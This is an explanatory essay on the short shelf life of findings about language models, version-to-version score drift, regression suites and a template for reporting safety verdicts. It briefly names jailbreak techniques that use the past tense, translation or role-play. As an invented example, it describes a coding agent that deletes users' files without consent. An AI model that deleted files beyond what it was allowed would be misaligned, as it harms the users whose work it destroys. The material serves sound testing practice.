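Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports that findings about language models last about 16 months on average. One finding, that models reason for too long about simple arithmetic, expired after about six weeks. The average apparently covers only findings that have expired, so it understates how long a typical finding lasts. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, overstates the problem by saying that most claims don't hold up a few months after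 publication, since more than half of the findings had not expired.

Choosing widely cited findings may also make lifetimes look shorter, because developers have the most reason to fix well-known faults. Most of the expired findings were failures that newer models no longer show, so we can infer little from the study about how long a clean safety result lasts.

Academic publishing lags behind these changes. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the study appeared online. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most AI traffic in data from Vercel, a web-hosting company, goes to models less than two months old. Vercel's customers may switch faster than most users, but people had probably stopped choosing many of the tested models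 by the time the studies appeared.

A dated finding about a specific model stays true even if newer models behave differently. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) contrasts the observation that GPT-4o achieved 68% in September 2024 with the general statement that "large language models achieve 68%", which may already be wrong when it is published.

### Scores that change between releases

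*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether scores carry over from one release of a model to the next. The study gave the same questions, from five benchmarks on truthfulness, fairness and safety, to three successive versions of each of four open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). On average, a score changed by 8.0 percentage points between one version and the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance. Scores fell in 47.5% of cases, so a newer version was not reliably better.

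Across three successive versions of Qwen, the score on BBQ, a bias benchmark, rose from 40.7% to 65.0% and then fell to 43.0%. A buyer who relied on the second version's score would have badly misjudged the third.

Some of these changes may come from the test itself. The researchers cut every answer off at 64 tokens, and one of their three prompt styles asked for reasoning before the answer. A newer model that reasons longer could reach that limit before answering. The models were also small, and four of the five benchmarks had been modified. The results therefore don't show how much scores change for the largest commercial models, but they support Fan and colleagues' advice to attach each score to an exact version and repeat the test for each materially new release.

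A model can also change while its name stays the same. In 2023, as VentureBeat reported, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's success rate at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that the model's behaviour had changed but that this was not evidence that it had lost ability. The test used only prime numbers, so a model that switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime" would show the same drop without getting worse at mathematics.

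Not every suspected change is real. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, NinjaHawk (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 questions every day, choosing ones the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. In early trials, the model had answered about 97% of the 2,336 candidate questions either correctly every time or incorrectly every time, so those questions would have been poor at detecting small changes. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days and 57.1% in the last ten. The difference was within the range expected by chance, though a real fall of up to about five percentage points would also fit the data.

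### Regression suites

A regression suite is a saved set of tests that developers rerun after each change to check that old faults haven't returned and that the system can still do its job. For the coding agent, the suite would include the shrunk case in which the agent deleted a file because the disk was nearly full and the bin was unavailable.

As with KataGo, a repair may cover little beyond the saved case. For example, the developer may have changed only the part of the software that handled that exact situation. Kaur distinguishes refusing particular wordings from avoiding the harm in general, and points to published attacks that get past safeguards by putting a request in the past tense, translating it or presenting it as role-play.

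The suite therefore needs variants, and the developer shouldn't see all of them before making the repair. These invented results are for version 3.3 of the coding agent, which its developer released to fix the deletion fault.

| Test, with 50 runs each | Result |
|---|---|
| The original case, with the bin unavailable | No deletions without consent |
| The same case with the request reworded | 2 deletions without consent |
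| The bin is full rather than unavailable | 9 deletions without consent |
| The user explicitly asks the agent to delete an old build | The agent does so in 31 runs |

The original case now passes, although 50 runs without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. The full-bin result shows that the repair was too narrow. The last row shows a new fault, which is that the agent now often fails to delete files when the user asks it to. An agent that never deleted anything would get a perfect score on a suite that tested only forbidden deletions.

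Even a good suite becomes less informative over time, as its cases leak into training data or developers tune the system to pass it. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some tests private and that reports compare success on known attacks with success on new ones. Testers should run each release of the coding agent on the old cases and some unseen variants, and search again for counterexamples.

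### A template for reporting a verdict

Kaur reviewed nine public documents on the safety of leading models and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents gave the information needed to correct for repeated prompts. The template below is shorter than Kaur's, which has more than 20 fields. The example entries in the template below are all invented.

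| Field | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact wording and the definitions of its terms | The agent never deletes a file that was in the project folder before the run unless the user has agreed. |
| Version | The model, software, settings and permissions | Version 3.3 on Linux, with the standard system prompt, default temperature and access to the project folder |
| Conditions | Which situations the tester covered and how they were chosen | Ordinary tasks drawn at random from users' English requests, plus the regression suite |
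| Number of runs | The number of different prompts and of repeats | 300 ordinary tasks run once each, and 50 runs of each regression case |
| Search effort | The methods, the budget and the success rate on planted faults | One automated search of 4,000 runs, using a method that found 9 of 10 planted faults |
| Oracle error | How often the oracle misses violations and raises false alarms | The script caught 98 of 100 staged deletions, and a person checked every flag. |
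| Date | When the runs took place | 2–13 November 2026 |

The verdict should be separate for each condition, because a single "pass" would hide the differences between them.

| Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Disk nearly full and bin full | Counterexample found: 9 of 50 runs |
| Ordinary tasks in English | No counterexample found in 300 runs, so the upper limit is about 1% for tasks like these |
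| Conversations of more than 200 messages | No counterexample found in 60 separate conversations, so the upper limit is about 5% |
| Requests in Hindi | Not tested |

The first row refutes the claim, whatever the other results. "No counterexample found" needs the number of runs beside it, because the same words could describe 3 runs or 30,000. "Not tested" means there were no runs, so the tests give no upper limit. If the row on Hindi were left out, a reader might assume that the limit for English also applies to Hindi.

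Testers should also save the raw outputs, since it may be impossible to run the test again. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that 10 of the 15 models named in its study were no longer available in August 2026. It also reports that, after a recheck of its existing data, only one of seven claims and assumptions behind its results remained strongly supported. Saved outputs make such corrections possible after a developer has retired the model.
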